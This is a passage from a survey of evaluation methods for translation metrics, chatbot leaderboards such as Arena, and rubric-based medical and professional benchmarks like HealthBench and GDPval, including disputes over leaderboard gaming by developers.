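| C | 2.1 | 79 |
| D | 4.0 | 70 |

Four systems make six pairs. The metric orders five of them as the raters do and reverses B and C, so its pairwise accuracy is 5/6 ≈ 0.83. Random guessing would average 0.5.

The raters barely distinguish B from C, and a different sample of sentences might have reversed the raters' order and given the metric a perfect score. Pairwise accuracy gives every reversed pair the same weight, so the metric would also have scored 0.83 if it had instead reversed A and B, which the raters separate much more clearly.

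Thompson and colleagues' remedy, soft pairwise accuracy, takes account of how certain each ranking is. For any two systems, the researchers randomly swap the two scores for each segment and recalculate the difference between the averages, and they do this 1,000 times. The share of trials that favour the first system at least as strongly as the real data is *p*. A value near 0 means that the first system is clearly better, a value near 1 that the second is, and 0.5 that the data cannot separate them. The metric's credit for the pair is

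credit = 1 − |*p*(raters) − *p*(metric)|

and its overall score is the average credit. If *p* for B and C is 0.45 from the raters and 0.60 from the metric, the metric earns 0.85 for that pair, even though it has the order wrong. With full credit for the other five pairs, it scores 0.98. If it had confidently reversed A and B, with 0.99 against the raters' 0.01, it would have earned 0.02 for that pair and 0.84 overall. A metric also loses credit for being sure that B beats C when the raters are not.

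Pairwise accuracy, the older measure, produced many ties between metrics. In one comparison at WMT 2022, it gave 21 metrics only 11 different values, while soft pairwise accuracy gave each metric a different value. WMT adopted soft pairwise accuracy in 2024. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true ranking of metrics, so they could not check directly which measure comes closer to it. As indirect evidence, they found that the new measure's results changed less when they left out some translation systems.

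Ties are a bigger problem at the segment level, because raters often give two translations the same score and a metric that scores to several decimal places rarely does. WMT's segment-level measure therefore sets a threshold and treats smaller differences between a metric's scores as ties.

### The results of 2025 and the changes of 2026

WMT25 covered 16 language pairs, with texts chosen for their difficulty. For 14 pairs, the raters used error span annotation (ESA), a simpler method related to MQM. They marked errors as major or minor, without categories, and then scored the whole translation from 0 to 100. The following averages, from Lavie and colleagues, cover the 14 pairs that had reference translations.

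| Metric | Basis of the score | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | A general language model's opinion | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | OpenAI's reasoning model o3, with a systematic procedure | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| chrF | Matching sequences of characters | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Matching sequences of words | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | A model trained on earlier WMT ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
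| Sentinel-cand | The translation alone, without the original | 0.572 | 0.494 |

Language models were best at ranking systems, but older overlap metrics did better than most of them on single segments. The organisers had not expected this and could not fully explain it. They included Sentinel-cand as a check, since a program that cannot see the original text should not be able to judge a translation's accuracy. It matched GPT-4.1 at the segment level, which raises doubts about how well segment-level scores measure the ability to judge a translation.

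Some teams had trained their translation systems to score well on particular metrics. When the organisers kept only systems unlikely to have been trained this way, COMET-22's system-level result rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1's barely changed. Lavie and colleagues warn developers not to evaluate a system with a metric they used to train it. Using a PARADISE score as a target carries a similar risk.

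Metrics also missed some failures that a person would notice at once, such as Serbian written in the Latin alphabet when the task required Cyrillic. The organisers tested how well each metric could identify translations that the first rater had scored below 10 out of 100. For Egyptian Arabic, a second human rater reached an F1 score of 98%, while the best metrics reached 84%. For Serbian, the figures were 86% and 74%. For Icelandic, however, the best metric scored higher than the second rater, at 54% to 46%.

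WMT26 (2026) changed both the references and the ratings. The organisers produced references by editing machine translations or generating them automatically. A metric that counts overlap with these references could favour systems whose output resembles the initial machine translation. Human raters used a revised protocol, cESA. According to *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report on a family of translation models, the official segment-level measure became a correlation between differences in score, so the segment figures for 2025 and 2026 are not comparable. WMT26 also added a task in which programs must identify error-free translations, which people could publish without checking.

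### Metrics that agree with raters as well as raters agree with each other

A correlation of 0.85 is hard to interpret without knowing how well a second person would have done. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) makes that comparison using seven earlier test sets in which several people or groups had rated the same translations. It treats one set of MQM ratings as the standard and ranks the other human ratings alongside the metrics. The table gives soft pairwise accuracy in percent.

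| Test set | Highest-scoring human ratings | A leading metric |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, English to German | 96.5 | 86.8 (BLEURT-0.2) |
| 2022, English to German | 94.5 | 94.9 (MetricX-23-QE-XXL) |
| 2023, English to German | 93.5 | 94.5 (GEMBA-MQM) |
| 2023, Chinese to English | 95.5 | 93.2 (GEMBA-MQM) |
| 2024, English to Spanish | 80.1 | 86.1 (CometKiwi-XXL) |

In 2020, human raters clearly outperformed the metrics for German, but in the later sets the best metrics usually matched them. The differences in the 2022 and 2023 rows are not statistically significant. For Spanish, the human ratings used ESA while the standard used MQM, so the difference in method may explain part of that gap.

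At the segment level, metrics often ranked above people, but Proietti and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to the measure used to rank them. Earlier research found that the measure favours continuous scores, whereas people give a limited number of distinct values. The same bias may have hurt GPT-4.1 at WMT25, since language models tend to give round numbers.

Proietti and colleagues think it is too early to claim that metrics match human raters. Some of the human ratings may have been poor. In the 2023 German set, which had only 145 segments, most of the human raters were in the same statistical group as BLEU. The Spanish texts may also have been too easy, because Sentinel-cand did as well as the human rater at the system level without using the original texts. Other studies have found that metrics perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text and miss certain errors, such as wrong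 gender or number.

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) offers more recent support, reporting that on some tasks, language models agree with human annotators as closely as the annotators agree with one another.

### Why the human standard stops separating metrics

Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of translations and picks the better one in 90 of them. A perfect metric would agree with this rater only 90 times. Another metric might share the rater's habits, and so repeat all ten mistakes, and also make five of its own. It would agree with the rater 95 times and rank above the perfect metric, although it would be right only 85 times.

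WMT has no way to tell these two metrics apart, because its only evidence of a mistake is a disagreement with the raters. When metrics are much worse than the raters, this hardly matters, since most disagreements are the metric's fault. Once a metric agrees with the standard as well as another competent rater does, a higher score may mean better judgement or closer imitation. Proietti and colleagues point to a metric whose developers achieved exceptionally high agreement by explicitly fitting it to the individual raters. (The example also assumes that one translation in each pair really is better.)

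Collecting more ratings of each translation would help. If three raters are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time, which would make it easier to distinguish between better metrics. Mistakes that the raters share would remain, as they did in Knauf and colleagues' panels of experts. The extra ratings would also take considerable work, since Freitag and colleagues estimated that a stable MQM ranking already requires about 950 ratings per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English.

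Other studies have tried to improve the individual ratings. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), professional translators revised error marks made by themselves, a colleague or a program. The second pass produced better annotations, and revising a program's marks took no more human effort than annotating from scratch. But if raters tend to accept what the program marked, the resulting ratings will favour metrics that resemble that program. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) tested a layout that shows raters two translations side by side, so that an error in only one of them is easier to spot.

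A different reply is to rank metrics by how much rating work they save when testers combine them with a small number of human ratings, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) does. A later section explains the statistical method for combining them. This ranking gives developers a practical reason to prefer one metric to another, but the human ratings are still the standard.

Only evidence from outside the ratings could show that a metric is more accurate than the raters. Freitag and colleagues mention two older proposals for gathering such evidence. In one, people read a translation and answer questions about its content. In the other, they fill in words missing from a reference translation, using the machine translation as a hint. A reader who has only the "East Africa" translation would name the wrong region in either test, even if a metric or a rater had scored the sentence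 highly.

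## Ranking chatbots by users' votes and adjusting for style

On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, visitors ask the questions and judge the answers, whereas at WMT the organisers choose the texts and recruit the raters. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

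LMSYS, a research organisation, launched the site in 2023. The project later became a company, LMArena, which renamed itself Arena in January 2026. According to Arena (2026), its text ranking covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes on 22 November. Across all its rankings, including those for images, video and coding, Arena reports over 82 million votes and ten million monthly users.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, have no answer key, and they explain that they ask visitors for comparisons because it is hard to get so many strangers to use the same grading scale. Later evidence supports that choice. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. Visitors became harder to satisfy, as the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to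 23.3% in the 14 pairs they judged often in both years. But their preferences between the same two models were stable, with no trend in the stronger model's share of decisive votes in 2024, when most of the votes came in.

### From votes to scores

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each language model a strength β, and the chance that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference in strength:

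P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

A logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so the difference in strength is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.4. If B beats C by the same margin, A leads C by about 0.8 and should win 69% of the votes between them, even if no user has compared the two. Arena can therefore rank hundreds of models without testing every pair.

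The prediction depends only on differences between the models' strengths. If every model became equally better or worse, the scores could stay the same, so a user cannot tell from them whether even the top model is good enough for a particular job.

The published scores are strengths rescaled to resemble chess ratings. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* explains that this rescaling does not affect the predictions. In chess, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking with 1,527 points, seven ahead of the second model and 34 ahead of the fifteenth. On the chess scale, it would win about 51% of votes against the second and 55% against the fifteenth. Most visitors would struggle to notice such differences in a few conversations.

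### Adding style to the regression

In August 2024, the operators tried to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) examined whether voters were rewarding long, heavily formatted answers. It added four features to the regression: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

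P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

To calculate each *z*, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' values on one feature by the sum of those values, then normalises the result. An answer of 40 words against one of 20 gives 20/60 ≈ 0.33 before normalisation, while 520 against 500 gives 0.02. The regression estimates each γ, the weight on a feature, from the votes, much as PARADISE estimated its weights from satisfaction ratings. The strengths β now describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same measured style.

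Take a model with a total advantage of 0.4, which gives it a 60% chance of winning. If 0.3 of that is due to longer answers, the remaining advantage is 0.1, and

1 / (1 + e^−0.1) ≈ 0.52

The model would win only about 52% of votes against answers of equal length.

In the real data, length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the other three weights rose to 0.111, 0.044 and 0.056 respectively. Much of the apparent preference for formatting may therefore have been a preference for length. The adjustment changed the rankings as shown below, where "hard prompts" are a more demanding subset of the visitors' requests and models can share a rank.

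| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The adjusted ranking was closer to the models' reputations, but this only weakly supports the adjustment because those reputations had prompted the analysis. LMSYS had no separate measure of the answers' substance to compare with the adjusted scores.

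### Whether style is a bias

LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and that length may be correlated with quality. A worked explanation of a maths problem is longer than a bare answer and often better. If voters prefer it for the explanation, the regression attributes some of that preference to length rather than to the model.

LMSYS said it planned to run a randomised trial, which could reduce this problem. Testers might show some voters an answer and others a padded version of it, then compare how often each wins. The trial would measure how many votes padding gains, but not whether voters are right to prefer the padded version.

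Adjusting for an answer's position on the screen is much easier to justify than adjusting for its style, because an answer is no more useful for being on one side. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company found that voters in one type of comparison favoured the answer on the left, and added position to the regression. Numbered steps, however, help someone following a recipe, and headings help someone searching a long reply, though both can also make a thin answer look thorough. The regression gives each feature one average weight, which mixes the helpful uses with the misleading ones.

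The operators have given reasons both for counting style and for adjusting for it. In their conference slides, they call human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric", and if that is the goal, presentation is part of what a good model provides. In the 2024 post, they wanted to separate the content of a model's answers from their style. The unadjusted ranking could reward developers for making answers longer without making them more accurate.

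The right ranking depends on what it will be used for. A company choosing a chatbot for the public may prefer the unadjusted votes, because they show which answers people like as written. A team that will impose its own format will find the adjusted ranking more useful. Both rankings average over people with different tastes, and a later section covers tests based on one user's own criteria. By August 2025, Arena seems to have adjusted for style by default, since it announced an exception for its search ranking, where style had different effects.

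### Votes, facts and experts

This choice would matter less if voters reliably noticed wrong answers. Chiang and colleagues report that visitors' votes agree well with those of expert raters, but experts are an imperfect standard too. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which collected preferences from 58 experts, reports that they agreed with one another about 80% of the time.

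Other evidence is less favourable. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers that contained deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Surge AI, a company that supplies human-rated data, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its examples, the winning answer contained a made-up line of dialogue from *The Wizard of Oz*.

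Surge's reviewers disagreed with 52% of the Arena votes in the sample, but this is not an error rate, because the reviewers' verdicts are also human judgements and Surge has a commercial interest in the quality of human ratings. Random votes between two answers would disagree with a reviewer half the time, but Arena's votes are clearly not random, because they separate models consistently. Unless the sample was unusual, the voters and the reviewers were probably looking for different things.

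These findings can be reconciled. Many requests, such as for a poem or advice, have no single correct answer, and visitors and experts may well agree about them. That agreement is weak evidence that visitors would notice a false date in a fluent paragraph. The programmers who approved the wrong code locations also had trouble noticing errors. A more direct test would use questions with known answers and count how often voters choose the correct reply, with separate counts for questions they can easily check and those they can't.

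*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical queries. This criticism is strongest for questions where voters cannot recognise a mistake. It is weaker when voters can test the answer, for example by asking for a short program and running it before they vote.

### The Llama 4 variant

Developers can also train or select a model to win votes. In spring 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in the ranking that differed from the one it released for download. The ranking's operators said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the customised version, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to tighten their rules. According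 to Surge, the customised version answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis.

When LMArena's *Arena-Rank* fits a basic Bradley-Terry model, without style control, to votes released in July 2025, the customised version of Maverick comes ninth, between Grok 3 Preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the ranking of November 2026, those two models stand 158th and 161st, while the downloadable Maverick is 260th. The customised version's score was therefore a poor guide to the downloadable model, but the gap of about 100 places is not an exact measure of what the customisation gained, because the two rankings use different votes and may treat style differently.

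### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the operators' reply

Shortly after this episode, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published an audit of the site, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined data on about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers, with samples they collected from the site. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking with its own models.

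Singh and colleagues' main finding was that developers could privately test several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see the scores and publish only the version they chose. The researchers counted 27 such versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

Choosing the best score from several versions of a model raises the result even if the versions are identical. If chance varies each score with a standard deviation of about ten points, the highest score among 27 identical copies will on average be about 20 points above the true value. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

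LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so their difference is ordinary noise. It also rejects a simulation in which private testing adds 100 points or more, because the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which Singh and colleagues chose. Their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes and expects this to shrink towards zero as new votes arrive.

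The reply is right that new votes will gradually correct for luck. But versions usually differ, and new votes will not remove the advantage of choosing the one voters like best. LMArena considers this a benefit, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Votes can do this only to the extent that they measure what makes a model good. If voters overlook errors in confident answers, private testing helps developers find the version that benefits from this. Willison adds that the operators' first public reply did not address the unpublished scores, which would have shown how well a developer's models do in general.

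The second dispute was about access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%. At the peak, a single model from either company appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka, a small company. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows. It also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models, but that disagreement was mostly about definitions. When models with downloadable weights are counted along with fully open-source ones, Singh and colleagues' estimates total 38.6%, close to LMArena's own 40.9%.

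Singh and colleagues tested whether the data gives developers an advantage by training three copies of a model on different mixtures. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
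| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, but general knowledge did not improve. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses no human votes and so cannot establish a gain in the real ranking. ArenaHard's results correlate closely with Arena's, at 98.6%, but that figure comes from models that developers had not trained in this way. The experiment shows that an advantage is likely, but not how large it is.

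Singh and colleagues also found that the site had stopped showing 205 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Removing models can distort a Bradley-Terry ranking, because using results against B to predict how A would do against C assumes that voters ask for similar things throughout. If B met A when most requests were in English and met C after many had shifted to Russian, the prediction could be wrong. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, removing one model halfway through changed the order of the others.

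### The rules and uses of the ranking in 2026

Arena has since adopted some of the audit's recommendations. The right-hand column follows Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private versions | Developers receive these scores privately; the ranking includes only publicly available models |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed number; developers may test several if Arena has capacity |
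| List every model removed from comparisons | Arena keeps a public list |
| Choose pairs according to how uncertain their scores are | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience" |

Other changes deal more directly with the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Since September 2025, a model that went through anonymous testing has carried a "preliminary" label until it gathers enough votes after release. These rules limit lucky scores and substituted models, but developers can still use votes to choose which private version to release.

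Developers use the site to decide which version of a model to release. Arena's *FAQ* says the company sells evaluations to them and to other businesses, so some of the companies it ranks are also its customers. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check the calculation but not the scores that remain private.

Arena has also begun to use evidence other than votes. Since June 2026, it has ranked AI agents separately, based on what happens during people's tasks, such as whether users download the resulting file, express disapproval or ask for another attempt. One measure, steerability, originally counted how often an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so agents that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and an agent that got the work right the first time received no credit. In September, Arena began assessing every turn it could judge,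 so that work that needs no correction also counts.

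## Written criteria: doctors' rubrics for health answers and users' own tests

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth a number of points. Judges who write one have to state what they are looking for before they see the answers, which voters on Arena never have to do. Much of the judgement goes into writing the rubric, and a different person or a program can then do the grading. A rubric can list what one particular question requires, whereas the translators who marked errors by type used the same categories for every text.

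HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies this method to health advice. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. The criteria come from 262 physicians. Each conversation ends with a message from a layperson or a health professional, and the model under test writes the reply.

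### Scoring one reply

A reply either meets a criterion or does not, and each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. The rules for *PanCanBench* (2026), a similar test about pancreatic cancer, require authors to write each criterion as a complete sentence, because a note such as "discuss with oncologist" leaves the grader to guess who should do what. Negative criteria describe faults, so a reply that "meets" one loses points. The score for a conversation is

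score = (points for all the criteria the reply meets) / (sum of the positive points)

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example from their own company's medical assistant. A clinician reports that a patient with haemophilia, a disorder that prevents normal clotting, is bleeding into a joint. The patient's blood pressure is falling despite treatment with clotting factor.

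| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluids to support blood pressure | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor and gives a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The score is (−10 + 7) / (10 + 7 + 8) = −3/25 = −0.12. The reply loses 10 points for leaving out the call for help and also misses the 10 points it would have earned by opening with it. Opening with that advice would have raised the score to 17/25 = 0.68, and putting it at the end would have raised it to 7/25 = 0.28. This rubric therefore gives more points for putting the call for help first than for giving the correct dose.

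HealthBench's overall score is the average over all conversations. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the algorithm as raising negative scores to zero before averaging, so a dangerous reply with a negative score lowers the average no more than a useless reply that scores zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official procedure as keeping negative scores and limiting only the final average to the range from 0 to 1. If one conversation scored -0.12 and another 0.62, the average would be 0.31 by the first method and 0.25 by the second.

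### How far physicians and the grader agree

Physicians wrote the criteria, but the language model GPT-4.1 applied them. To check the model's grading, OpenAI had physicians decide whether replies met 34 criteria that recur in many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these physician verdicts on 29,511 cases, nearly all judged by two physicians.

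The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", two physicians giving random verdicts in that proportion would agree about 65% of the time, so kappa is a little under 0.4. The comparison with GPT-4.1 uses macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that the rarer verdict counts equally. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians, who scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the type of conversation. By this measure, the model applied the criteria about as well as another physician would have.

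Even so, changing the grader can change the results considerably. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.698 for agreement with the physicians, who scored 0.672 for agreement with one another. But when Gemma graded OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the score was 6.9 points higher than the one OpenAI had published, and 11.6 points higher on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. Some of the gap may come from differences in how the two teams ran gpt-oss-120b. Still, two graders can agree with physicians equally often and differ in leniency, so scores are comparable only if the same grader produced them.

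Borgohain and Mariathas also examined why physicians disagreed. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The rest depended on the individual case. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, but on only 13.4% of those in which the medical evidence was uncertain, about the same as in cases with no uncertainty (13.2%). Test designers could therefore prevent some disagreement by adding missing facts, though not in every case, because asking for those facts is one of the skills that HealthBench tests. The improvement would also be small, since this kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

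No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the remaining disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent. The check also leaves out the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations. It covers only judgements of whether a reply meets a criterion, but physicians might also disagree about whether the criterion belongs in the rubric and how many points it deserves.

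### Objections to the criteria and the points

*OPD Before RL* (2026) lists some of the criteria for grading answers to a question about neck pain from looking down at a phone. A reply earns nine points for explaining how to relieve the strain and improve posture, and six for suggesting less texting and more calls. It loses five for not naming the symptoms that would require professional help. Omitting the advice about calls therefore lowers the score more than omitting the warning signs, and another physician might well have given the warning signs more weight.

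*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no clear reason for ranking one criterion above another and no formal link between the criteria and medical evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, tested the second complaint on HealthBench Professional, a newer test for clinical work. The paper used a language model, with manual checks, to compare the test's criteria with treatment guidelines. Of 985 clinical criteria, 881 (89%) had support in a guideline, 67 had no counterpart there and 28 contradicted it. For the other nine, the guideline noted a lack of consensus or evidence. This answers the complaint about evidence fairly well, at least for the newer test. It doesn't justify the number of points each criterion carries, because a guideline may support two pieces of advice without ranking them.

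Zheng and colleagues have a different objection, that an average rewards scattered partial correctness. Their own test has 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 equally weighted criteria each, and a reply earns credit only from the tenth criterion onwards:

credit = max(0, criteria met − 9) / 21

A reply that meets nine criteria scores zero, and one that meets 20 scores 11/21 ≈ 0.52 instead of 0.67. Eleven leading models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria but scored between 17.8% and 32.9% under this rule. A reply can still pass the threshold without giving the most important advice. Zheng and colleagues accept that equal weights do not reflect how serious an error is.

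The threshold is ten because physicians who wrote their own answers to 285 of the cases met an average of 10.19 out of 30 criteria. Many of these physicians were still in training. Even so, the rubrics, which other doctors wrote, probably require more thoroughness than a normal competent answer contains.

### Scores in 2026 and the comparison with doctors

In 2025, OpenAI reported HealthBench scores of 32.0 for GPT-4o and 59.8 for its reasoning model o3. On HealthBench Hard, they scored 0.0 and 31.6. HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026. About a third of its examples came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians and 48.1 without it, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0. Physicians with unlimited time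 and web access scored 43.7.

By summer, GPT-5.6 had reached 60.5, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results. This score includes a deduction of 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. A variant called GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 3,618 characters per reply, so its score fell by about 4.8 points, from 62.4 to 57.7. Arena's operators had estimated the effect of length from votes, whereas this test uses a fixed rate. The original HealthBench now has length-adjusted scores too, so the scores of about 56 to 57 on LLM Reference's *HealthBench* page for GPT-5.6 models are not comparable with o3's unadjusted 59.8.

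The models' lead over the physicians should be treated with caution. Doctors do not normally write chat-style replies, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* notes about an earlier comparison. OpenAI also built the test on which its own models came first. Bias in the grader may be a smaller part of that problem than OpenAI's influence over what the rubrics reward, which is harder to rule out. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that model graders working from a rubric did not favour their own family's answers, although the experiment had only one model per family.

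A test that didn't use HealthBench's point system gave a similar result. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), one group of physicians wrote replies, and a separate panel rated both their replies and the models' for qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness. Across 3,500 responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians. The models' lead is therefore less likely to come only from the rubrics, but the same company ran both tests, and neither measured whether patients fared better.

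### GDPval and the judgement of whole pieces of work

Another OpenAI test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), used holistic judgement instead. Professionals compared complete pieces of work and chose the better one, giving a single overall verdict without building it up from separate criteria.

The 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. People with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as documents, spreadsheets and slide decks. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other people in the same occupation compared unlabelled deliverables, at least one of which was made by a human expert. Each comparison took over an hour.

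The graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. If they were choosing between two equally common answers, that would be a kappa of 0.42, close to the figure for HealthBench's physicians. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but there is no sign here that written criteria alone make experts agree much more. An automatic grader that OpenAI trained on this task agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

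The comparison was not perfectly blind. Claude often wrote in the first person, OpenAI's models used many dashes, and Grok sometimes gave its own name, so a grader could guess which model had produced a file.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated as good as the expert's or better. That result is from 2025 and doesn't show how well the models of late 2026 would do. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reused the tasks with a small Gemini model as the judge instead of expert graders. The model agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons, but with so few comparisons, the true rate could be from about 55% to 84%.

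### What each method misses

The graders in GDPval could penalise faults that nobody had predicted. More than half of the PDF files GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, which few rubric writers would have thought to list. After Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to inspect its files as images and check its work, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

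*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric scoring with pairwise comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 produced legal work for 30 tasks at three levels of quality, in response to prompts that asked for more or less depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance. Then 51 lawyers either scored the three versions of a task with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs.

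| | Rubric | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality version scored higher or chosen | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlations make the difference look larger than it is for a single judgement because they pool the lawyers' verdicts. Each pair of quality levels in a task received about 17 comparisons. If 17 independent judges are each right 67% of the time, their majority verdict is right about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each judge is right 54% of the time.

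Length explains much of the remaining difference. The better versions were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues collected 300 further comparisons in which the worse version was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share would reduce 66.9% to about 56%, barely above the rubric's 54.2%. This adjustment may be too large, because careful legal work often needs more words, and length may have raised the rubric scores too.

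The rubrics also had trouble with this kind of difference in quality, giving the same points to better and worse versions in about three-quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons. For instance, two memos may both mention a clause, although only one works out its consequences. *SoK* (2026), a review of ways to grade legal answers, points out that the experiment raised or lowered every aspect of quality together. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and a rubric records those differences.

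A comparison produces a winner even when both answers are unacceptable. A physician can prefer one of two replies about the haemophilia patient even if both leave out the call for help, whereas the rubric gives both a low score and identifies the reason. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that testers can derive a preference from two rubric scores, but cannot work out which criteria an answer met from a preference alone.

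A preference derived from rubric scores may not match people's actual choices, however. *CriterAlign* (2026) tested ways to predict which of two pieces of code people would prefer. Scoring each piece separately against a rubric predicted their choice only about half the time. A model that compared the two pieces on each criterion was right 61.8% of the time, slightly more often than one that gave a single overall verdict. Testers can therefore keep the list of criteria and still let judges see both answers together.

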